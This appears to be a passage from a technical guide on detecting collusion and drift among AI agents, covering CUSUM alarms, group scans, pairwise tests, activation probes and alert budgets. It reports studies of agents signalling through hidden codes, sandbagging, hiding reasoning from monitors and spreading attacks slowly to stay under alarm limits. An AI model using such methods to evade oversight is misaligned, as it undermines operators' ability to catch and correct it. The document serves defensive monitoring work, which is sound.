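A detector that follows each agent separately can miss coordination, because agents can act together without changing how each one behaves on average. Suppose two sales agents each raise their price in half of all hours and lower it in the other half. If they decide independently, they make the same move half the time. They then begin to follow a shared signal and make the same move 90% of the time. Each agent still raises its price in half of all hours, so its own stream looks the same as before. A stream that records whether the two moves match does show the change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the 90% and 50% match rates is 0.37 per hour, so for an ARL of 938 Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 19 hours.

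Coordination can also leave traces too weak to detect in any single agent, for example when each agent does a small part of a forbidden task. In an experiment cited in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

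### Average, largest score or best group

Suppose an operator watches 100 independent agents, each with a standardised score at every step. The average of the 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. If coordination raises every agent's score by 0.2, the average rises by two of its own standard deviations. A CUSUM on the standardised average, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, detects the shift in about 4 steps. The same CUSUM on one agent's stream would take about 200 steps.

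The average works badly when only a few agents coordinate. If five agents shift by one standard deviation and the other 95 stay the same, the average rises by only 0.05, half its standard deviation, and the detection delay grows to 38 steps. Huang (2023) explains in *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* that procedures that assume every stream changes also add in noise from the streams that did not.

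Alternatively, each agent can have its own CUSUM, with an alarm when the largest crosses the threshold. With 100 agents and a threshold of 5, false alarms would come about every 9 steps. Restoring the combined ARL to 938 requires an ARL of 93,800 for each agent's CUSUM, which means a threshold of about 9.6. A shift of one standard deviation in a single agent then takes about 20 steps to detect instead of 10. If five agents shift by that much, the first alarm comes after about 12 steps, because one of them usually has a run of high scores by chance. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) describes this kind of rule as very simple but notes that it performs poorly when many streams change. In the example where all 100 agents shift by 0.2, the rule takes roughly 60 steps to detect the change.

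A scan statistic finds the group of agents whose scores together give the most evidence of a change. For a given group size, that group is the agents with the highest scores, so the detector can sort the agents instead of trying every combination. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five agents from 100, and searching so many groups makes a high combined score more likely by chance.

The effect of that search on delay can be estimated in the same way as for mixtures of shift sizes. Suppose the detector gives equal weight to every group size and divides each size's weight equally among the groups of that size. For an ARL of 938, the total log-likelihood ratio from the five coordinating agents has to reach ln 938 + ln 100 + ln 75,000,000, or about 29.6. It grows by 2.5 per step, so the delay is about 12 steps. The delay is probably a little shorter, because groups that contain four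 of the five also gain evidence. If all 100 agents shift, there is only one group of that size, and the delay is about 6 steps.

| Alarm rule, combined ARL of about 938 | All 100 agents shift by 0.2 | Five agents shift by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all agents | 4 steps | 38 steps |
| Largest individual CUSUM | about 60 steps | about 12 steps |
| Scan over groups of every size | about 6 steps | at most about 12 steps |

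The scan performs nearly as well as the better of the other two rules in both cases, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows how many agents might be involved. These figures assume that the operator knows the size of the shift.

Statisticians have developed several versions of this idea. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012), the operator assumes what fraction of the streams will change, and the method uses that fraction to reduce the noise from the rest. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) proves that a modified mixture rule achieves the minimum detection delay for shifts in the average of normally distributed streams.

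*Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) tests each stream for a change and then checks whether too many streams look slightly unusual. Among 100 healthy agents, on average about one has a p-value of 0.01 or less at any moment, so a single such agent is no cause for concern. Five or more at once would happen by chance in only about one check in 290. Higher criticism compares the actual count with the expected count at many cut-offs, so the operator doesn't have to choose one in advance.

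### When agents share a cause

The calculations above assume that healthy agents vary independently, but agents often run on the same model, call the same tools and work through the same queue of tasks. Even a weak correlation slows detection. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.05, the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.244 instead of 0.1. A shift of 0.2 in every agent is then only 0.8 standard deviations instead of 2, and the CUSUM takes about 14 steps to detect it instead of 4. Adding more agents barely helps, because at this correlation the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.22.

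If an operator overlooks the correlation between agents and standardises the average with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.244, a CUSUM designed to average 938 steps between false alarms will raise one about every 17 steps.

Outside events can also change the behaviour of many agents at once. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* built 99 agents from the tweet histories of members of the US Congress and asked them about public health over seven years. The detected shifts clustered around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Questions about general politics and candy showed no similar pattern. The agents' behaviour did change at about the same time and on the same topic, but the cause was the pandemic, not an agreement among them.

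Comparing a group of agents with all the others cancels out any change that affects every agent equally. Mohsin and Rahman's scan statistic does this by subtracting the remaining agents' average score from each candidate group's average and dividing by √(1/m + 1/r), where m is the number of agents in the group and r the number outside it. For the five coordinating agents in the example, the statistic rises by about 2.2, but a model update that raised all 100 scores by the same amount would not change it.

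If all 100 agents coordinate, however, the statistic cannot detect it, because no unaffected agents remain for comparison. A frozen baseline or a separate control group can reveal that all the agents have changed, but not whether a new model or an agreement caused the change. When only a few agents share a cause other than coordination, the statistic can raise a false alarm. Five agents on the same difficult project may stand out from the other 95 just as a coordinating group would, so the comparison group should have similar tasks, tools and models.

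### Tracking pairs

To detect the two sales agents from the opening example, the operator has to track the dependence between their scores. Neither agent's own scores have changed, so the average and the largest individual score would not reveal them. The operator can use the e-detector for independence mentioned earlier or multiply the two standardised scores at each step. On average, this product equals the correlation between the scores, which is zero when the agents are independent.

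The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of agents. One hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has its own detector with an ARL of 938, the operator gets about five false alarms per step. To average one false alarm every 938 steps across all pairs, each detector needs an ARL of about 4.6 million.

The higher thresholds lengthen the delay less than one might expect from that number, because delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. Suppose the correlation between two agents' normally distributed scores rises from 0 to 0.5, as in Wu and Yang's simulation. Each step then provides 0.144 nats of evidence on average. Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 48 steps if the operator watches only that pair and about 107 steps if the operator watches all 4,950 pairs. If the agents work in ten separate teams of ten and the operator watches only the 450 pairs within teams, the delay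 is about 90 steps.

The strength of the correlation affects detection time much more than the number of pairs does. With all 4,950 pairs under watch, a rise from 0 to 0.2 takes about 750 steps to detect. An operator should therefore put more effort into finding a score that coordination affects strongly than into reducing the number of pairs. A record of who sent messages to whom, for example, may show much stronger dependence than suspicion scores do.

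### Testing whether a partner responds to a code

A correlation between two agents doesn't show whether one influences the other. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a test that can help detect such influence. If a message contains a hidden code, the intended partner should react to the message's exact wording, while an outsider who doesn't know the code should react only to its meaning.

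The test starts from a logged prompt in which the partner received a message. A language model rewords the message while keeping its meaning. The operator then replays both versions of the prompt several times to the partner and to an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model without the partner's private instructions and notes. For each, the test measures how much the distribution of actions differs between the two versions, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), and subtracts the difference that random variation alone would produce. The score is the partner's result minus the outsider's.

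Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by DeepSeek v4-flash. In the markets with a code, one seller told another to hold its price by starting a message with S, or to lower it by starting with L. Each condition had ten markets. A separate monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, read all the sellers' messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

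| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and hidden code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, hidden code and stated intention | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

The gap separated markets with a code from those without one, but the monitor did not. It flagged honest markets more often than those with only a code, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When given only the messages from the seller sending the code, it returned "no" for all 50 markets.

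A shared model or task could make two sellers' prices move together, but it would not normally make one of them react to wording that doesn't affect an outsider. The test therefore helps to rule out shared causes. It can't detect sellers who keep prices high because they share a bonus, or a code that relies on the choice of topic instead of the wording. Two agents with a harmless private shorthand would probably also react differently from an outsider.

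The evidence comes from one market game and one model, with colluders who did not try to evade the test. A script supplied the coded messages, so the result shows that the test can detect a partner following a code, but not that agents would invent one. Testing 160 hours of trading took 7,360 replies, so the test is better suited to checking a pair that a detector needing less compute has already flagged than to watching every pair continuously.

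### Combining signals from inside the models

Developers can also look for coordination in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* scores every agent in a group with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, and compares several ways of combining the scores. One takes the largest score. Another assumes that two of the four agents collude and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. The comparison also includes a method that doesn't use the scores and instead averages the similarity between activations over all pairs of agents.

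The study trains the probes on committee discussions from its benchmark, NARCBench, in which four agents vote on a decision. In half of the runs, some of the agents have instructions to steer the vote secretly. The study then tests the probes on new tasks without retraining them. In one, an agent counts cards at blackjack and tells a partner when to raise its bets, using a code the two have just invented and hidden in ordinary table talk. On each of four open models, the best way of combining the signals reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on blackjack.

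Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that monitors that read only the table talk did badly. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

No method of combining the signals was best on every task. The average similarity between pairs detected every colluding blackjack game on Llama 3.1 70B at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On tasks such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price, the best method, the difference between the top two and bottom two scores, detected only 38% of colluding runs at the same rate. These tasks had 36 honest runs for each model, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate precisely.

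The probes also transferred poorly to unprompted collusion. Of 480 rounds of a task where two agents approve or reject each other's work, 229 contained collusion. The best of five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. The study has not established whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly.

The study proposes a sequential version because the monitor's results were weak at strict thresholds. After each round, the monitor would convert its statistic into a multiplier and update a running product, as in an e-process. With the proposed conversion, a p-value of 0.01 gives a multiplier of about 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64. For a 1% chance of a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 100. Three rounds with a p-value of 0.01 would bring the product to 88, and a fourth would take it past the threshold.

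The researchers have described this version but not tested it. Its guarantee requires a p-value that is valid given everything in the earlier rounds, which is likely to be difficult because probe scores from one conversation probably depend strongly on each other. Like any single e-process, the product would also respond slowly to collusion that began after months of ordinary work, so an e-detector would suit that case better.

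### Instructions mistaken for decisions

In NARCBench's training runs, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this with agents that received the same instruction and refused. Their benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions, each with three to eight agents, and 1,476 code reviews. It also includes agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons. Every agent in the main experiments ran on Qwen3-14B.

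They found three ways in which earlier evaluations can mislead:

- **Scoring after the vote.** A rule that flags any discussion containing a vote for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model. Before the vote, it caught nothing.
- **Detecting the instruction.** A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text.
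- **Comparing with monitors that have nothing to find.** In 57% of the attempts to collude, no colluder argued publicly for the preferred option before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe that beats such monitors may therefore owe its lead to information they never had.

The next table gives results from before the vote and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones.

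| Monitor | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Probe trained as in NARCBench, largest score | 6% |
| Word-frequency classifier on public messages, group scan | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers, largest score | 86% |
| Same probe, sum of positive log-likelihood ratios | 85% |
| Same probe, group compared with everyone else | 76% |
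| Probe trained on agents' own choices, largest score | 45% |

Scanning for a group did not improve detection here, plausibly because one colluder's score already stands out in a committee of at most eight. The scan did identify exactly the right colluders by comparing each group with the other agents, and it did not need their number in advance. But the probe mostly responded to the instruction, so this mainly meant identifying the agents that had received it.

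To look for evidence of the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents the same prompt and let them choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights and left it out of the prompts. The probe trained with refusers still identified the agents with that goal with an AUROC of 0.995. This makes probes more promising for finding an agent whose goal has changed through tampering or training than the results with refusers alone suggest.

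Honest cooperation remained hard to distinguish from collusion. The worst false alarms from the probe trained on choices came from agents coordinating privately for legitimate reasons. The researchers think the probe responds more to private agreement than to hidden intent. They rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal, and their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

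The study also ran its monitor during the discussion. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, the monitor caught 93% of attempts, usually in the same round that the instruction arrived. These attempts began with a sudden change in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor would detect agents that drift into collusion over weeks.

### False-alarm guarantees and new wording

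Mohsin and Rahman set their alarm threshold from honest discussions, using a standard method that guarantees a chosen false-alarm rate if new honest discussions resemble the old ones. The guarantee failed when agents' private instructions used wordings absent from the probe's training data. Honest agents with these instructions scored higher, so more of them crossed the threshold than intended.

The fix was to set the threshold on discussions whose wording was also new to the probe. The actual false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%, and the monitor still caught 86% of attempts. An operator can do the same by keeping some prompt templates out of training and using them only to set the threshold.

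A change of task caused the same problem. When the researchers moved the monitor from committee votes to code reviews, its AUROC was 0.994, but the threshold set to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%, and it gave 4.0% in the opposite direction. In the test with a goal trained into the weights, the threshold flagged 21% to 28% of the runs without that goal, although the probe ranked the agents almost perfectly. As with a change of model, the operator has to reset the threshold, which requires only honest examples from the new task.

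Agents that knew about the monitor were harder to catch. With the threshold unchanged, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade it. Most of this drop occurred because scores fell overall, and resetting the threshold reversed much of it.

### When only the text is available

Probes need access to every agent's activations, so they can't be used on closed models or on agents that other companies run. Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) is the closest published method to a sequential test that uses only text. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as combining several text-based tests over repeated runs with fixed groups of agents, and point out that it does not include agents that refuse an instruction to collude. It could therefore also confuse receiving an instruction with acting on it.

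Text may still be the better source of evidence when agents coordinate openly. On a published set of discussions where collusion arose without instructions, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.89. The NARCBench researchers used the same kind of task and found mentions of coordination in only 2 of their 229 collusive rounds. But they looked at the agents' justifications and later reflections, while the word-count classifier used the messages between agents, which may explain the difference.

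Some coordination will remain undetectable. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) uses information theory to show that covert signalling escapes every black-box test if it is sparse enough to leave visible behaviour almost unchanged.

### Control charts for a whole population

An operator can also check whether the population as a whole has changed, without looking for a coordinating group. In their adaptation of Shewhart's charts, Helm and colleagues ask every agent the same 50 questions at each time step and embed the answers. They measure how far the set of agents has moved between any two steps and reduce these distances to one value per step. The chart raises an alarm when that value differs from its average in a reference period by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

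In the main simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini exchange answers and store what they learn. The correct answers to ten of the questions change over time, so healthy agents have to change too. The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its reference period was frozen. These mostly stopped when the reference covered the latest 200 steps instead.

The researchers then had one agent give the others a fixed false reply in up to 75% of its answers. When the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, the chart with the rolling reference raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart stayed mostly within its limits, while the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

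Helm and colleagues prove that this weakness goes beyond one simulation. Under their assumptions, a large enough set of bad agents can move the population by any amount up to a fixed ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm as close as they like to the ordinary false-alarm rate, provided they spread their false replies over enough time. Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary.

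The study doesn't test adversaries that coordinate with each other, so it offers only indirect evidence on collusion. It also used the whole recording, including later steps, to place each point on the chart. A live version would have to fix its coordinates from an early period, and an agent that misbehaved during that period could distort them.

A population chart also doesn't identify the agents responsible for a change. A separate chart for each agent might, but 100 charts with an ARL of 938 each would together raise a false alarm about every 9 steps. The operator could keep the population chart for detection and compare individual agents only after it raises an alarm, using a stricter threshold to allow for the 100 comparisons.

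## Setting the threshold from an alert budget and checking it

The operator should set the threshold according to how much time reviewers have, because even a good detector is of little use if it produces more alarms than they can investigate. The operator should then test the threshold on recorded logs before relying on it.

### From reviewer hours to a threshold

Suppose an operator runs 200 agents, each with its own CUSUM, and scores every agent once an hour, which gives 33,600 scores a week. The reviewers have 10 hours a week, and the operator reserves three of them for checking randomly chosen sessions. An alarm takes an hour to investigate on average, so the other seven hours are enough for seven alarms a week. The detectors therefore need an ARL of 33,600/7 = 4,800.

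In general:

required ARL = scores per week × hours per case ÷ hours per week left for alarms.

The time per case is usually the least certain of these numbers, so it is best measured on past cases, including the slow ones. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. That deadline is for a first decision, and a full investigation may take much longer. In the example, an average of half an hour per case would allow an ARL of 2,400, while an average of four hours would require 19,200. With k = 0.5, the corresponding thresholds would be 5.9 and 8.0.

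The number of false alarms varies from week to week. With an average of seven a week, chance alone produces 11 or more in about one week in ten, which is over 10 hours of work. Shared causes such as a tool outage make the bad weeks worse. An operator who can't borrow reviewers should therefore plan for an average below the number of alarms the reviewers can handle in a week. Any other detectors on the same agents, such as a second CUSUM with a smaller allowance, have to share this budget.

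The random checks are the only part of the budget that covers sessions no detector has picked out. At three a week, reviewers check 156 sessions a year. If they find no misbehaviour, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of sessions contain it, provided reviewers can recognise it. Random checks can reveal a common problem that the detectors miss, but ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean checks.

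### What a tighter budget costs

The table gives detection delays in hours for the 200 agents, using Siegmund's approximation with k = 0.5. Shifts are in standard deviations.

| False alarms | ARL | Threshold h | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About five a day | 938 | 5 | 10 | 38 | 142 |
| One a day | 4,800 | 6.6 | 14 | 61 | 354 |
| One a week | 33,600 | 8.6 | 17 | 95 | 990 |

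Cutting false alarms from five a day to one a week adds only seven hours to the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation. It adds more than two days for a shift of half a standard deviation and five weeks for a quarter. A tight alert budget therefore mostly delays the detection of small shifts, which the allowance of 0.5 cancels out on average.

A smaller allowance recovers much of the loss. With k = 0.25 and a threshold of 15.5, the operator still gets one false alarm a week. The delay in detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation falls from 990 hours to 279, and the delay for half a standard deviation falls from 95 to 59. A shift of one standard deviation takes 21 hours to detect instead of 17. An operator with few reviewer hours should probably accept that trade-off, because the reason for running a CUSUM is to catch slow misbehaviour. The budget matters much less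 when the drift keeps growing, as in the earlier ramp examples.

### Why most alarms can be false

The ARL determines how many false alarms reviewers get, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how common misbehaviour is.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 95% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it flags on average 0.95 bad ones and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Even if it caught every bad session, that share would stay just under 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to nearly half.

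Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that caught every one of those records could raise a false alarm on at most one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach such a low rate while catching at least half of the intrusions.

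Security teams still face this problem. In one large operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to measurements cited by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

### How far accumulation helps

Adding up evidence helps when misbehaviour continues from one session to the next. Suppose one agent in 10,000 has begun to misbehave in every session, and the monitor still flags 95% of bad sessions and 1% of normal ones. The odds that a given agent is the bad one start at 1 to 9,999, and each flag multiplies them by 95. The probability is still under 1% after one flag, but it rises to 47% after two in a row and 99% after three.

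A drifting agent is unlikely to misbehave in every session. If it misbehaves in 5% of them, the monitor flags 5.7% of all its sessions, compared with 1% for a healthy agent. Each session then provides far less evidence, and it takes about 170 sessions on average to bring the odds that the agent has drifted to even.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. Under the retry pattern described earlier, in which 30% of false flags lead directly to another, a second flag raises the probability to only about 3%, instead of 47%. Combining evidence from several flags also doesn't help if an agent misbehaves only once.

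*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the base rate as the share of users who are hackers, which is small. Acting on every signal is wasteful because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The study therefore analyses waiting-time policies for responding to signals. A CUSUM similarly accumulates evidence before raising an alarm.

For a CUSUM, the relevant base rate is how often agents begin to drift. Suppose five of the 200 agents do so each year, and the detectors find all five. With one false alarm a day, about 1.4% of the year's alarms are real, and with one a week, about 9% are. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must also number five a year, which requires an ARL of about 350,000 and a threshold of 10.9 with k = 0.5.

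At this lower false-alarm rate, the CUSUM would still find a shift of one standard deviation in 22 hours, compared with 14 hours at one false alarm a day. A shift of half a standard deviation would take six days. The smallest shift in the table would take about 20 weeks, although a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and the same ARL would need only 19 days. Accumulating evidence can therefore overcome a low base rate when the drift lasts and the allowance k suits its size.

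### The rates OpenAI has observed

Few figures from live monitoring have been published. The most useful come from OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use, reported in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each completed interaction, including the agent's reasoning, and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers. Over five months and tens of millions of interactions, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

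This works out at six or seven moderate alerts a day, which would take a little over three hours to review at half an hour each. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised such an alert on at most one interaction in 20,000, so its false-positive rate at that severity is at most about the same. That upper limit is within a factor of five of the rate Axelsson thought might be unattainable.

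The figures don't measure the natural rate of misbehaviour. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, which raises the figures above that rate. Missed cases would lower them, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees are likely to notice and report the more obvious cases.

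Later figures come from simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the opening parts of real internal coding sessions and had the new model continue them with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor then graded the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Only synthetic tests of the monitor have triggered level 4.

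OpenAI gave the rates in a chart, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports the highest as 0.00251, or about one task in 400. This shouldn't be read as a 50-fold increase over the earlier alert rate, because one figure comes from live sessions and the other from simulated endings. OpenAI also warns that its severity levels aren't directly comparable with those in earlier reports.

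The difference still matters for planning. If one session in 400 were bad, 19% of alarms from the monitor with 95% detection and 1% false positives would be correct, instead of under 1%. An operator can't use another company's figure to find out which rate applies. Random checks would also be slow, because reviewers making three checks a week would find a one-in-400 problem only about once every two and a half years.

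OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the new model as better aligned, but also found that it is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and that it could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour the monitor no longer catches.

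### Replaying clean logs

The thresholds in the table assume that scores are independent and normally distributed. Scores from real logs are neither, so the calculated threshold is only a starting point. The operator checks it by running the detectors over old logs from ordinary operation and counting the alarms.

If false alarms occur at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in n steps is exp(−n/ARL), which is about 5% when n is three times the ARL. A replay of 14,400 steps without an alarm therefore supports an ARL of at least 4,800 with 95% confidence. With 200 agents scored hourly, that replay takes three days of logs. Supporting an ARL of at least 33,600 takes three weeks of logs without an alarm.

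However, a detector that meets the required ARL will often fail a short replay. One with an ARL of exactly 4,800 raises three alarms on average in 14,400 steps, and even one with twice that ARL has only a 22% chance of raising none. A longer replay that allows some alarms is better. In 30 days, or 144,000 steps, a detector with an ARL of 4,800 raises 30 alarms on average. If the replay produces 20 or fewer, the operator can again be 95% confident that the ARL is at least 4,800. A detector with twice the required ARL passes this test 92% of the time.

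Three days of logs from 200 agents also cover only three days of outages, releases and busy periods. Those events affect many agents at once, so the logs give less information than the same number of independent steps would. Spreading the replay over several weeks helps by including more of these events. Starting each detector a few days before the counting begins also helps, because a sum that has just started at zero is less likely to cause an alarm.

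Checking the threshold requires logs that were not used to set the baseline or the threshold. For testing filters, Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting security data by time, using older alerts for development and newer ones for testing, and reporting how performance declines. A random split would put sessions from the same week in both sets and hide that decline.

Nobody can be certain that a log is clean, so reviewers should check every alarm in the replay. But if the operator removes sessions just because they caused an alarm, the replay will overestimate the ARL.

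### Injecting drift

Clean logs contain no drift to detect, so the operator measures detection by adding artificial drift to them. The simplest method is to pick an agent and a starting time at random, then raise each later score by a little more than the last. Repeating this with slopes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 standard deviations per step, and with small constant shifts, shows where the detector becomes too slow. This method preserves the logs' noise, daily rhythm and correlations, which a formula would leave out.

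Raising scores directly assumes that misbehaviour raises them. A more demanding method replaces a growing share of ordinary sessions with recorded bad ones and runs the real monitor on the mixture. If bad sessions score three standard deviations above average, replacing another 0.8% of sessions each day raises the average score by about 0.001 standard deviations per hour. This method tests the score as well as the accumulation, which matters because no threshold will help if the monitor gives bad sessions ordinary scores.

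Some injected drifts will coincide with alarms that would have occurred anyway, so a detector may appear to find many of the slowest drifts without having detected them. Running the detector on each log with and without the injection reveals those cases. The number of injections limits how precisely the detection rate can be estimated. If a detector finds 80 of 100 drifts in time, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 71% to 87%.

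The operator has to compare detectors at the same ARL. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5 detects a shift of half a standard deviation in 38 steps, while one with k = 0.25 and a threshold of 11.65 takes 43. But the first gives five times as many false alarms. With its threshold raised to match the second detector's ARL of 4,800, it takes 61 steps. The operator should therefore adjust every candidate to the same ARL on the clean logs before measuring delays.

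Rerunning an agent, unlike replaying its log, may not reproduce its earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes testing a new monitor on a small set of environments in which a long-running model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. However, the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the environments, so a run without an alarm may mean that there was nothing to catch. Tests based on known incidents also reveal little about new kinds of misbehaviour.

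OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. An operator who makes similar adjustments should repeat the injections after each one, because slow drifts are the first to go undetected.

### Forecasting the alarm rate of a new model

Logs from an old model can't show how many alarms a new one will cause. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers a way to estimate this in advance by having the new model continue real conversations from the old one. Models showed evaluation awareness about as often in these simulated conversations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests.

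The forecasts aren't precise enough to set a threshold alone. In a check on ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's simulated rates of misbehaviour differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. If a forecast puts an agent's ordinary flag rate at 2% when the true rate is 3%, the earlier CUSUM for a rise from 2% to 6% would have an ARL of roughly 1,100 sessions instead of 6,700. The operator can start with the forecast but should replace it with live data as soon as reviewers have checked enough sessions.

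### Harmless sessions that look bad

Ordinary logs may contain too few of the sessions that a monitor misclassifies, so a test set should add hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble misbehaviour. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built 1,500 of them as part of the synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used to test their detectors. In a typical one, a colleague asks for a report to be sent to the company's own audit address. The benchmark also has 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads an attacker's instructions and refuses to follow them.

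Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as the number of steps, suspicious keywords and recipients outside the company. The table compares the classifier's results with the share of sessions that contain at least one of the keywords.

| Type of session | Share the classifier flagged | Share with a suspicious keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 23.9% |
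| Hard negative | 11.6% | 97.3% |
| Failed attack | 18.7% | 94.7% |
| Successful attack | 55.4% | 71.0% |

A monitor that relied on the keywords would flag harmless lookalikes more often than real attacks. The classifier mostly avoided this because it gave more weight to outside recipients. Few of the hard negatives include outside recipients, so they don't test whether a detector can handle a legitimate message to an outsider. An operator whose agents write to customers should add such cases.

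The classifier caught 88% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker for the rest of the session. It caught only 8% of those in which the agent complied for one or two steps and then recovered, and 23% of those with a single bad step hidden later among normal ones. An overall detection rate would not have shown these differences, so the operator should report results separately for each type of misbehaviour and each type of harmless session.

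Language models can be much worse at recognising hard negatives. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked Llama 3.3 70B to check the quality of the sessions it had generated, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because they contained suspicious content. A manual audit of 1,200 sessions from the whole benchmark found that 99.6% were correctly labelled. The model was checking data, not monitoring an agent, but a monitor could make the same mistake.

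An increase in how often hard negatives occur can cause false alarms in a detector that accumulates evidence. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of ordinary sessions and nearly every hard negative. If an annual audit raises the share of hard negatives from zero to 2%, the flag rate rises from 10% to almost 12%. The CUSUM can't distinguish this from a small drift. The operator should therefore inject hard negatives at a gradually increasing rate, to mimic real drift, and count any extra alarms as false.

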